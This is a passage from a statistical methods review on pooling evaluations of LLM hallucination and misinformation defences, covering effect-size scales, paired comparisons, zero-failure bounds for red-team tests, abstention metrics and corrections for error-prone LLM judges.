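Hardly any two benchmark papers agree on all six parts, so a reviewer who insisted on a perfect match might have nothing to pool. Even supporters of narrow questions acknowledge the problem. In *Broad versus narrow research questions in evidence synthesis*, Remiro-Azócar and Gorst-Rasmussen (2024) want reviews to specify estimands because a health service decides whether to pay for a particular treatment for particular patients. But they accept that the added terminology and methods can make a review harder for decision-makers to follow, and that very specific questions from different countries are hard to combine into one assessment. Remiro-Azócar and colleagues add that narrow questions leave fewer trials to analyse and may remove the shared comparators that link treatments nobody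 has tested against each other.

Gene Glass, one of the inventors of meta-analysis, defended broad reviews against the complaint that they mix apples and oranges. Thomas, Kneale and colleagues (2024) quote his reply in *Determining the scope of the review and the questions it will address*: "comparing apples to apples is trivial". He meant that diverse studies let reviewers ask why effects differ. Deeks and colleagues say that combining apples and oranges can be meaningless for someone interested in either one, but may be reasonable for a wider question about fruit. They require reviewers to be clear about the question that all the studies address.

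Thomas and colleagues give the example of a review of newer antidepressants for children and adolescents. The reviewers wanted to know whether these drugs, as a class, improve depression, which they could answer by pooling trials of different drugs. They also wanted to estimate each drug's effect separately. If the drugs' effects differ for reasons nobody can explain, the pooled effect may still answer the first question, but a doctor can't use it to choose which drug to prescribe.

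The same reasoning allows some broad pooling of misinformation defences. An average across many methods, models and topics could answer the question "Do methods that make a model check its answer lower the false-answer rate on factual questions?" A developer would learn whether the general approach tends to work, but not which product to buy. Pooling all four outcomes would answer roughly this question: "Do researchers who publish a defence against something called misinformation usually report an improvement?" Most readers could guess the answer, and it wouldn't help anyone choose a defence.

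Some parts of the template therefore need to match more closely than others. Models and topics can vary within a pool, because users want to know whether a result carries over to new ones, and differences between studies help show this. The outcome and the aggregation rule should match, because changing either alters what the result measures. The type of comparator should match too, because a gain over an undefended model is not comparable to a gain over a rival defence. Studies with an adversary should be pooled separately from studies without one, unless the review is explicitly about the difference.

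Reviewers can follow these rules and still search widely. Thomas and colleagues distinguish the scope of a review from the individual comparisons within it, so one review could collect studies of every kind of misinformation defence, sort them by outcome and scoring rule, and pool results only within each group. Some groups might contain only two or three studies. Thomas and colleagues warn that changing a review's questions in response to the data, as reviewers might do by merging these small groups, can produce false conclusions. They also warn that reviewers can choose a narrow scope to get the result they want, so the grouping rules belong with the inclusion rules that reviewers write beforehand.

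## Converting different metrics to one scale

Even studies with the same outcome and scoring rule may report a fall in percentage points, a relative fall in errors or a rise in accuracy, so a reviewer has to convert them to one kind of effect size before pooling. For an outcome with only two values, such as "false" and "not false", four counts are enough:

| | False answers | Other answers | Total |
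|---|---|---|---|
| With the method | a | b | n₁ |
| Without the method | c | d | n₀ |

The false-answer rate is p₁ = a/n₁ with the method and p₀ = c/n₀ without it. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024) describes the main ways to compare two such rates in medical trials. There, "risk" means the share of people who have the event, so here it means the share of questions that get a false answer.

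- The risk difference is p₁ − p₀. Its variance (the square of its standard error) is p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀.
- The risk ratio is p₁/p₀. The variance of its natural logarithm is 1/a − 1/n₁ + 1/c − 1/n₀.
- The odds ratio is (a/b) ÷ (c/d), where a/b is the number of false answers for each answer that isn't false. The variance of its logarithm is 1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d.
- The standardised mean difference (SMD) is for scores such as ratings. It is (m₁ − m₀)/s, where m₁ and m₀ are the average scores and s is the standard deviation of the individual scores, pooled over both groups. Its variance is roughly 1/n₁ + 1/n₀ + SMD²/(2(n₁ + n₀)).

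Reviewers pool ratios as logarithms because ratios are not symmetric around 1, the value that means no effect. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equal effects in opposite directions, but their average is 1.25. Their logarithms, −0.69 and 0.69, average to zero, which correctly indicates no effect.

### Two studies that both halve errors

Two hypothetical studies show how much the choice of scale matters. In each, a model answers 500 questions with a defence and 500 without it, and never abstains. Study A uses a weak model and Study B uses a strong one.

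| | Study A | Study B |
|---|---|---|
| False answers without the method | 200 (40%) | 20 (4%) |
| False answers with the method | 100 (20%) | 10 (2%) |
| Risk difference (standard error) | −20 points (2.8) | −2 points (1.1) |
| Risk ratio for a false answer (standard error of its log) | 0.50 (0.105) | 0.50 (0.382) |
| Risk ratio for a correct answer (standard error of its log) | 1.33 (0.043) | 1.02 (0.011) |
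| Odds ratio for a false answer (standard error of its log) | 0.375 (0.144) | 0.49 (0.393) |

Both methods halve the error rate. Study A's method prevents false answers for ten times as many users, and it raises accuracy by 33% in relative terms, compared with 2% for Study B's. Study A's method also does better on the odds ratio, though by a smaller margin.

The choice of event also decides which study dominates a pooled estimate. If the reviewer pools the risk ratios for a false answer, weighting by precision as usual, Study A gets 93% of the weight and the result is 0.50. If the reviewer pools the risk ratios for a correct answer from the same data, Study B gets 94% of the weight and the result is 1.04, a gain in accuracy of only 4%. Odds ratios avoid this problem because swapping "false" and "correct" only inverts the ratio. Higgins and colleagues suggest choosing the event before the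 analysis, usually the less common outcome. For most models on factual questions that is the false answer, but on a very hard test it could be the correct one.

The choice of scale can also change the rankings. Norton, Miller and colleagues (2012) found in *Rank reversal in indirect comparisons* that risk ratios, risk differences and odds ratios can put the same treatments in very different orders. Here, if Study B's method had given 9 false answers instead of 10, its risk ratio would be 0.45 and it would rank first on that scale, but Study A's method would still rank first on the other two.

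### Which scale suits which question

A service operator is likely to want the risk difference, because it shows how many users a defence will save from a false answer. But it applies only to services with a similar starting rate of false answers. Subtracting Study A's 20 points from the rate of a service that answers 10% of questions falsely would give an impossible −10%. Pooling the two studies' risk differences gives a fall of 4.3 points, which matches neither study's result.

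The risk ratio is a good scale for measuring what fraction of the errors a method removes. Deeks and colleagues report that, in medicine, risk ratios for an adverse event have been more consistent across studies than risk ratios for its absence. Nobody has shown that the same is true for language models, so a reviewer should check whether the conclusion also holds on other scales. Deeks and colleagues advise against choosing the scale that makes the studies' results most consistent, because that can make the pooled estimate look more precise than it is.

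The odds ratio is convenient for pooling studies with very different starting rates, but readers often mistake it for a risk ratio. They could then read Study A's odds ratio of 0.375 as "62.5% fewer false answers" when the true fall is 50%. The 62.5% rounds to the survey's 63%, but nothing suggests that Liu and colleagues made this mistake. The two ratios are close only when false answers are rare, as in Study B.

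A reviewer can pool results on one scale and report them on another. Pooling the two odds ratios gives 0.39. For a service that answers 10% of questions falsely, the starting odds are 0.1/0.9, or 0.111. Multiplying by 0.39 gives odds of 0.043, which is a false-answer rate of about 4%. For a service that starts at 40%, the same calculation gives about 21%. Reporting both rates shows readers that the benefit depends on the starting rate.

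The SMD is for studies that measure the same thing on different scales, such as truthfulness ratings from 1 to 5 in one paper and from 0 to 100 in another. Deeks and colleagues also give a formula for combining ratings with yes-or-no results, which multiplies the log odds ratio by √3/π, or 0.5513. This gives an SMD of −0.54 for Study A and −0.39 for Study B. The formula assumes that the yes-or-no result comes from a continuous measurement with a logistic (bell-shaped) distribution and the same spread in both groups. This is plausible if a judge rated each answer and the researchers counted everything below 3 as false. It is less plausible if the answer is a date that is either right or wrong. Treating the results as scores of 0 and 1 and calculating the SMD directly gives −0.45 for Study A and −0.12 for Study B, so the choice of method matters a lot when errors are rare.

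### When both versions answer the same questions

The standard errors above treat the two groups as separate samples. When both versions answer the same 500 questions, as is usual, the correct standard error depends on how far their errors overlap. Let R be the number of questions where the method removed a false answer, and N the number where it introduced a new one. The net fall is (R − N)/n, and its variance is:

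[R + N − (R − N)²/n] ÷ n²

Papers that publish only the two rates reveal R − N but not R or N. The table gives two possibilities for each study.

| Study and overlap | R | N | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, the method adds no new errors | 100 | 0 | 1.8 points | 16.5 to 23.5 points |
| A, errors with and without it are unrelated | 160 | 60 | 2.8 points | 14.5 to 25.5 points |
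| B, the method adds no new errors | 10 | 0 | 0.6 points | 0.8 to 3.2 points |
| B, errors with and without it are unrelated | about 20 | about 10 | 1.1 points | −0.1 to 4.1 points |

For Study B, whether the data are compatible with no effect depends on the overlap. The truth is probably closer to the rows with no new errors, because even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions (*Adding Error Bars to Evals*, 2024), and a model's results should agree with those of a modified version at least as much. The same paper recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation between the two sets of scores. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends paired comparison generally, because it gives more precision without extra data. Errors on questions that share a passage or a language tend to occur together, so these questions need a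 further correction, which *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes.

Medical reviewers have the same difficulty with crossover trials, in which each patient receives both treatments in turn. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) examined 83 such trials of glaucoma treatments. A large proportion tabulated their results as if different patients had received each treatment.

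One remedy is to assume a correlation r. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* gives the variance of the difference as SE₁² + SE₀² − 2r·SE₁·SE₀, where SE₁ and SE₀ are the standard errors of the two averages. With r = 0.5, Study A's standard error would be 2.0 points. Because r is a guess, the reviewer should try several values and check whether the pooled result changes.

For paired data, analysts sometimes use N/R as the odds ratio, as in *Pharmacological prevention of postictal agitation after electroconvulsive therapy*, a review that includes crossover trials. If Study A's method had removed 130 false answers and introduced 30, N/R would be 30/130, or 0.23, although the ordinary odds ratio would still be 0.375. N/R is calculated only from questions where the versions differ, while the ordinary odds ratio compares the overall rates. A reviewer who mixes the two across papers would see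 differences that have nothing to do with the defences.

### What can't be converted without raw counts

A reviewer can still use a paper that gives no counts if it reports an effect and its uncertainty. For a difference, the standard error is the width of the 95% confidence interval divided by 3.92. For a ratio, the reviewer first takes logarithms of the two limits. An exact P value can replace the confidence interval. In an example from Higgins and colleagues, a risk difference of 0.03 with P = 0.008 lies 2.652 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.011.

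Percentages rounded to whole numbers can make a risk ratio imprecise. On 500 questions, "4%" could mean 18 to 22 false answers and "2%" could mean 8 to 12, so Study B's risk ratio could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.67.

Several common metrics can't be converted from the published score alone.

F1 for the label "fake" does not count the real articles that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. Suppose a test has 500 fake and 500 real articles. A detector that catches every fake and wrongly flags 250 real articles has an F1 of 0.80. So does one that misses 150 fakes (30%) and wrongly flags 25 real articles. To calculate an odds ratio, a reviewer needs the numbers of true and false positives and negatives. These can be recovered from precision, recall and the number of articles of each kind, but not from F1 alone.

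Text-overlap scores measure how many words or phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. If the reference is "The treaty was signed in Paris in 1898", a false answer that only changes the year to 1889 shares seven of the eight words, while the correct answer "1898" shares only one. These scores are not based on a count of false answers. A reviewer could calculate an SMD from their averages and standard deviations, but it would measure a difference in wording.

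An average rating on a 1-to-5 scale doesn't show how the ratings are distributed. An average of 4 could come from giving every answer a 4, or from giving three-quarters of the answers a 5 and the rest a 1. If 1 means "false", the false-answer rate is zero in the first case and 25% in the second. Reviewers can calculate a standardised mean difference (SMD) if the paper reports the standard deviation, but the result depends on the test set. A rise of half a point is an SMD of 0.5 if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1, and an SMD of 1 if the questions are so similar that the standard deviation is only 0.5. Reviewers also need to check that the number in brackets is a standard deviation and not a standard error. Higgins and colleagues call confusing the two particularly misleading. With 500 questions, that mistake would make the SMD about 22 times too large.

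TruthfulQA has two multiple-choice scores. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model gives the single true option a higher probability than any false one. Because MC1 counts questions, it can be converted to an odds ratio, but that ratio only measures how the model ranks options, since the model never has to write an answer and can't abstain. MC2 is the average share of its probability that the model puts on the true options. A model could score 0.55 by putting 55% of its probability on the true options every time, or by putting all of it there on 55% of questions and none on the rest. Neither score can substitute for the rate of false written answers, as RepBend's collapse on the written version of the same test showed.

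### Studies that observe no failures

Some defences show no failures in testing, but their true failure rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% confidence limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Zero false answers to 500 questions are therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.6%.

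Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this rule to red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful output. Kaur acknowledges that the rule dates from 1983, and the paper's contribution is to work out which safety claims it can support. For the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, a result with no failures gives an upper limit of 0.57% on the failure rate, or about one failure in 174. The next table gives Kaur's figures for how often a model would have no failures by luck.

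| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.01% | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |

An AdvBench run with no failures is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1% and very weak evidence against a rate of 0.1%. Kaur therefore argues that critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether go too far, since a few hundred prompts are enough to detect common failures. But no practical number of fixed prompts would be enough to detect very rare and serious failures.

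Comparing two systems takes far more data than setting a limit for one. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability would take about 3,679 prompts per system. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the probability is only 22.6%. The 1% and 0.5% rates are assumptions, which Kaur calls defensible rather than authoritative.

The limit of 3/n also assumes independent trials, but benchmarks often contain many prompts written from one template. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to roughly 1.1%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and prefers a model that includes the correlation directly.

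We also learn little from a failed attack if it would have failed anyway. Kaur recommends running the attack on a model known to have the dangerous capability and publishing how often it succeeds there. When testing a defence, researchers can use the undefended model for a similar comparison. If the attack rarely succeeds without the defence, its failure with the defence is little evidence that the defence works.

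Zeros cause a different problem in pooling, because the formula for the log odds ratio divides by every count. Software usually adds 0.5 to each count. Suppose a third study finds 10 false answers in 500 without the defence and none in 500 with it. Adding 0.5 gives an odds ratio of 0.05, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.003 to 0.80. Adding 0.25 instead gives 0.02. Peto's method, which compares the observed number of failures with the number expected if the defence had no effect, needs no correction and gives 0.13. Deeks and colleagues prefer it for failure rates below 1%, provided that the groups are of similar size and the effect isn't very large. The effect in this example is large, so 0.13 probably understates the benefit. With so few failures, a reviewer should publish the counts and treat any single ratio with suspicion.

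If neither the defended nor the undefended model fails, the study contributes nothing to a pooled ratio, and standard practice is to leave it out. A defence with no failures in 2,100 trials has a much lower upper confidence limit on its failure rate than one with no failures in 100, but this is not a reason to prefer it, because the difference reflects how many trials the researchers chose to run.

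### Abstention as a second outcome

A model that can decline to answer has three possible results: correct, false and abstained. OpenAI's SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, records them separately (OpenAI, *Introducing SimpleQA*). *Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) gives the results for two OpenAI models. The last row and column below are calculated from its percentages.

| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | Relative change |
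|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24% | 22% | −8% |
| False | 75% | 26% | −65% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% | |
| False, as a share of attempted questions | 76% | 54% | −29% |

These are two different models rather than one model with and without a defence, but the same arithmetic applies. A review could report the newer model as a 65% improvement, a 29% improvement or an 8% loss, depending on the metric. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would rank the older model first, even though it gives almost three times as many false answers.

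Most benchmarks report only accuracy or a similar metric. The paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examined give no credit for "I don't know". It shows that guessing is always the best strategy under such scoring, because abstaining never earns a point, while a guess might.

The paper proposes telling the model the penalty for a wrong answer. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the model's confidence is above t. At t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and gpt-5-thinking-mini would score −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper prints 2, which doesn't match its formula), and the scores would be −56 and −201. gpt-5-thinking-mini would lead at any penalty above about 0.04 points. These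 scores are calculated from answers the models gave without knowing the penalty, and they might have abstained more often if they had known it.

A score that combines false answers and abstentions into one number is useful when its readers agree on how heavily to penalise a false answer. Readers of a meta-analysis won't all agree, because they use models for different purposes, and a wrong dose of medicine does more harm than a wrong film date. A meta-analysis should therefore pool the false-answer rate and the abstention rate separately. Subtracting both from 100% gives the correct-answer rate.

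The second outcome also helps show whether a method has taught a model to recognise what it doesn't know or only to answer less often. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with a reward for answers that were either correct or openly uncertain. On PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity, the trained model abstained on 55.2% of questions and was right on 40.2% of the rest, compared with 22.3% accuracy before training. Assuming the original model answered every question, which is nearly true, false answers fell from about 78% of all questions to 27%. If the original model had abstained on 55.2% of questions at random, the figure would have been 35%, so answering less could account for most of the fall. The benefit of the training is clearer in the correct answers, which made up about 18% of all questions, compared with 10% under random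 abstention. The paper also reports a test in which the model had to answer, which helps separate a change in caution from a change in knowledge.

Papers differ in what they count as an abstention, and some also differ in what they count as a false answer. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) identifies abstentions by looking for phrases such as "not sure" in the first sentence, so "I'm not sure, but it was 1898" would count as an abstention even though it contains an answer. It also counts reasoning models as abstaining when they run out of space before finishing. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a test of 100 questions adapted from TruthfulQA in which abstention is the only correct response. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that the model answered at all, so a true answer counts as a hallucination and a model that declined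 every question would score perfectly. The paper states that this measures enforced abstention rather than TruthfulQA performance, but a reviewer who copied the rate from a table might not notice.

### Discernment and general distrust

Researchers who study how people respond to misinformation have faced a similar problem. Suppose that people believe 40% of false headlines and 70% of true ones. One course on misinformation lowers belief in false headlines to 25% and leaves belief in true ones at 70%. Another lowers them to 25% and 55%. The two courses would score the same on a test with only false headlines. But discernment, the gap between belief in true and false headlines, grows from 30 to 45 points after the first course and stays at 30 after the second, which has only made people more distrustful.

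This also happens in real studies. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* ran experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong on fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. All three can make people more suspicious of both true and false information. *The Misinformation Susceptibility Test (MIST)* therefore scores discernment, distrust and gullibility separately.

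The meta-analysis *Spotting false news and doubting true news* combined 303 effect sizes from 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as much more accurate than false news, with a standardised difference of 1.12. They were slightly better at rejecting false news than at accepting true news, with a difference of 0.32. The researchers couldn't have separated these two findings using only ratings of false news.

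The same reasoning applies to a model that checks claims or resists false statements from users. If every test item is false, a model that rejects everything gets full marks. A reviewer should check whether the test set includes true items and, if it does, extract the results for true and false items separately. If a paper has only false items, the reviewer should put its result in a separate group, because no conversion can recover how the model treats true ones.

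The mix of true and false items can affect the result. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, warns that some of the increase in scepticism may be an artefact of study design, for example when a study contains more false items than true ones. People who see mostly false headlines have good reason to become suspicious. The mix in a test can't affect a language model's answers if the model is given each item separately, but the model can learn a similar bias if most of the claims in its training examples are false.

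## Errors in judges and test sets

The conversions above all start from a count of false answers. A judge produces that count, usually by comparing each answer with a reference answer from the test set, and both the judge and the reference answer can be wrong.

### How a faulty judge changes a score

Two numbers describe the mistakes of a judge that sorts answers into "false" and "not false". The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of false answers that the judge marks as false. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other answers that it wrongly marks as false. The judge's count therefore includes most of the false answers and some of the others:

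observed rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

Suppose the judge has a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, both with and without the defence. If the defence lowers the true rate from 40% to 20%, the observed rates are 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 42% and 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 26%. The true reduction of 20 points appears as 16. In general, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, which is 0.8 here.

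Relative changes can shrink much more. The table shows the effect of the same judge on the two hypothetical studies from the previous section, in which a defence halved the errors of a weak model (Study A) and a strong one (Study B).

| | True rates | Observed rates | True relative fall | Observed relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study A | 40% to 20% | 42% to 26% | 50% | 38% |
| Study B | 4% to 2% | 13.2% to 11.6% | 50% | 12% |

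In Study B, most of the answers that the judge marks as false are correct. A reviewer who saw only the observed rates might conclude that the defence works much better on weak models, although it halves the errors of both weak and strong models.

A faulty judge can make a system look better or worse than it is. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the example of a judge that catches 70% of incorrect answers and accepts 90% of correct ones. The measured rate of false answers is then too low when the true rate is above 25% and too high when it is below 25%.

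### When the judge's errors differ between systems

If the error rates are the same for both systems, a judge that is better than guessing can shrink a gain but can't create or reverse one. If they differ, it can do both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems with the same true attack success rate, 0.5, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The judge's scores are 0.46 for one system and 0.60 for the other. Only one pair of error rates fits each system's figures:

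| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Observed rate | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses more of System A's failures and raises more false alarms about System B. Readers could not tell this from a paper that reported only that its judge was 80% accurate.

A defence can cause the same problem by changing how answers look. For example, training a model to admit uncertainty may add phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" to its answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested the effect of adding such phrases without changing the facts. The test used 1,000 answers from GPT-4, 156 of which people had judged to be wrong. Llama-3-8B, a small model used as the judge, accepted 95.0% of the correct answers in their plain form but only 47.8% when they contained a hedge.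 It rejected 46.8% of the wrong answers in their plain form and 87.2% when hedged. With these rates, the formula gives an observed false-answer rate of about 12% for the plain answers and 58% for the hedged ones, although the true rate is 15.6% in both cases.

The larger Llama-3-70B was much less sensitive, and the same calculation gives 15% and 19%. Human judges were not swayed by hedges. These are 2024 models, but even a shift of 4 points could hide a modest real gain.

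Newer judges also differ in how well they cope with changes of style and length. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked seven judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to choose between a correct answer and one with a planted error. One version of the test padded the flawed answer to about twice its length. Most judges scored above 90% on most measures across the full test. But on 245 harder items, the best and worst judges were 74 points apart in how often they chose correctly both with and without the padding. The researchers selected these items because at least one judge had failed on each, so the gap overstates the differences on ordinary questions.

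*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) divided the outputs in six datasets into four groups by length and found that the effect of length on judges' accuracy depended on the dataset, so no fixed adjustment would correct for it. The judge's instructions matter too. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), accuracy stayed between 96% and 97% under three prompts, while a measure of the judges' leniency fell from 81% to 52%.

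### Correcting the score

Solving the formula for the true rate gives a correction:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)

In Study A, (0.42 − 0.1)/0.8 gives back 40% and (0.26 − 0.1)/0.8 gives back 20%. Epidemiologists have used this correction, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for language models.

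Researchers have to estimate the two error rates by having people label a sample of answers that the judge has also scored. This adds uncertainty. In the formula below, adapted from Lee and colleagues, o is the observed rate on n test answers, π is the corrected rate, and people have labelled m₁ false answers and m₀ others:

variance = [o(1 − o)/n + π² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀] ÷ (TPR − FPR)²

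With a perfect judge, the standard error of Study A's 20-point fall is 2.8 points. If people label 100 false answers and 100 others from each version of the model, the standard error of the corrected fall is 5.5 points. Using one labelled sample of 200 for both versions would lower it to 3.8 points, but this assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both.

Assuming that error rates are the same across systems is risky. Correcting Systems A and B with the average of their error rates would give 0.38 and 0.62, widening a false gap of 14 points to 23. Correcting each system with its own error rates would give 0.50 for both.

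Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in a real comparison. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions with known answers from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher. The table shows estimates of that difference based on each of two judges.

| Method | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
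|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −11.5 points |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The judge's raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared error rates made the error larger. Both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. With separate error rates, the interval for Mistral Large ran from −63.5 to +52.8 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the human labels and adjusts them using the judge's scores on the other answers. Its estimate put the right model ahead but overstated the gap almost threefold.

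Checking the judges' error rates would have revealed the problem. Mistral Large's true positive rate minus its false positive rate (TPR − FPR) was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so the judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Fiedler recommends publishing these figures for each model, with confidence intervals, and making a weaker claim when the figures are poor. Some methods try to model the variation directly. For example, one version of the method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows a judge's error rates to differ between kinds of output.

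### How many human labels the correction needs

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels produce a confidence interval less than 10 points wide, even though the judge catches only 70% of false answers. The interval is narrow because the judge rejects 70% of all answers, the same share it would reject if every answer were false. This puts the corrected false-answer rate at 100%, and the interval can't extend above that. If the judge rejected half of the answers, the same formula would give an interval about 21 points wide with 200 labels. Narrowing it to 10 points would take nearly 900 labels, split equally between false answers and others.

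When only 20% of answers are false, most of the uncertainty from the labelled sample comes from the false positive rate (FPR), because it applies to the other 80%. Labels that help estimate the FPR are then more useful. Lee and colleagues therefore suggest starting with about ten labels of each kind and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

Researchers who can afford human labels could use them to score the systems directly, without a model judge. Lee and colleagues' result implies that, for a judge that is equally accurate on false answers and others, the correction can be more precise than direct scoring only if that accuracy is at least about 85%, even with unlimited test answers. At 90%, the correction is more precise only if the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbots,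 was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another test, AlpacaEval.

A reviewer who has only the published scores usually can't apply the correction because it requires the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues note that jailbreaking studies rarely report a judge's performance separately for each model. The reviewer can try a range of plausible error rates, but the results may be too uncertain to help. In Study B, where the true risk ratio is 0.50, fixing the TPR at 0.9 would give an estimate of 0.69 with an FPR of 8% and 0.27 with an FPR of 11%.

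### Re-scoring hallucination detectors

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows how changing the judge can affect published results. It re-tested methods for detecting false answers from models. Earlier papers had often labelled an answer false when its ROUGE score, which measures text overlap with a reference answer, was too low. The researchers compared this rule, using a threshold of 0.3, with GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to more than 11,000 questions from three test sets.

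Three annotators first labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to one of the test sets, NQ-Open, to check both judges. ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini each flagged 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong. But only 40% of the answers that ROUGE flagged were wrong, compared with 74% for GPT-4o-mini. The sample deliberately included many answers on which the two judges disagreed, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary answers. It also covered only one model, so it can't show whether GPT-4o-mini's error rates were the same for Llama.

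The researchers scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing scores 0.5. The table gives averages over the three test sets for four of the six detectors.

| Detector | Llama: ROUGE | Llama: GPT-4o-mini | Mistral: ROUGE | Mistral: GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
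| Semantic entropy (how much repeated answers differ in meaning) | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Eigenscore (how much the model's internal states differ between answers) | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank (a measure of the complexity of those states) | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |

Switching the judge from ROUGE to GPT-4o-mini changed the ranking. With ROUGE, eRank came first on Llama and Eigenscore on Mistral, whereas semantic entropy came first on both models with GPT-4o-mini.

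Answer length explains part of the change. ROUGE scored answers of more than 100 tokens (words or parts of words) below the threshold whether or not they were correct, and Eigenscore was strongly correlated with length. A detector that flagged long answers therefore scored higher for matching ROUGE's mistakes. When the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's NQ-Open answers several times, without adding any content, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964. The same bias could affect tests of defences meant to prevent false answers, because a defence that only made answers shorter could reduce the number that ROUGE counts as false.

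The abstract's figure of a drop of "up to 45.9%" needs the same care as the 63%. It comes from one detector, perplexity, on one model and test set, where the AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. That is a fall of 31%; the 45.9% comes from dividing the difference by the new score instead of the old one. Both percentages are measured from zero, but guessing scores 0.5, and measured from there the detector lost about three-quarters of its advantage. The study also counts refusals as hallucinations, so its labels are unsuitable for calculating a false-answer rate that excludes abstentions.

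### Wrong labels and unsuitable items

A judge that follows the reference answers perfectly will still make mistakes if some of those answers are wrong. Suppose 3% of a test set's reference answers are wrong, and the judge marks every true answer to those questions as false. In Study B, the rates would appear to fall from 6.9% to 4.9%, a relative fall of 28% instead of 50%. In Study A, the relative fall would still be 46%. Label errors therefore distort the relative fall more as models improve.

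*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) looked for labelling errors in QAGS-C and SummEval, two sets of summaries labelled for content that the source text doesn't support. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini classified the summaries, gave reasons and marked the passages they judged unsupported. Where a model disagreed with the original label, two people decided which was right. They often sided with the model, and the models' measured accuracy rose on both datasets once the labels were corrected.

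Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but rechecking only the items on which the model and the label disagreed favours the models. If a model agrees with 800 of 1,000 labels and reviewers side with it on half of the other 200, its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. It cannot fall, because nobody rechecks the other 800 items, and the model and the label may both be wrong about some of them. The models' explanations may also have influenced the reviewers. A fairer audit would include a random sample of the agreed items and hide which verdict came from the model.

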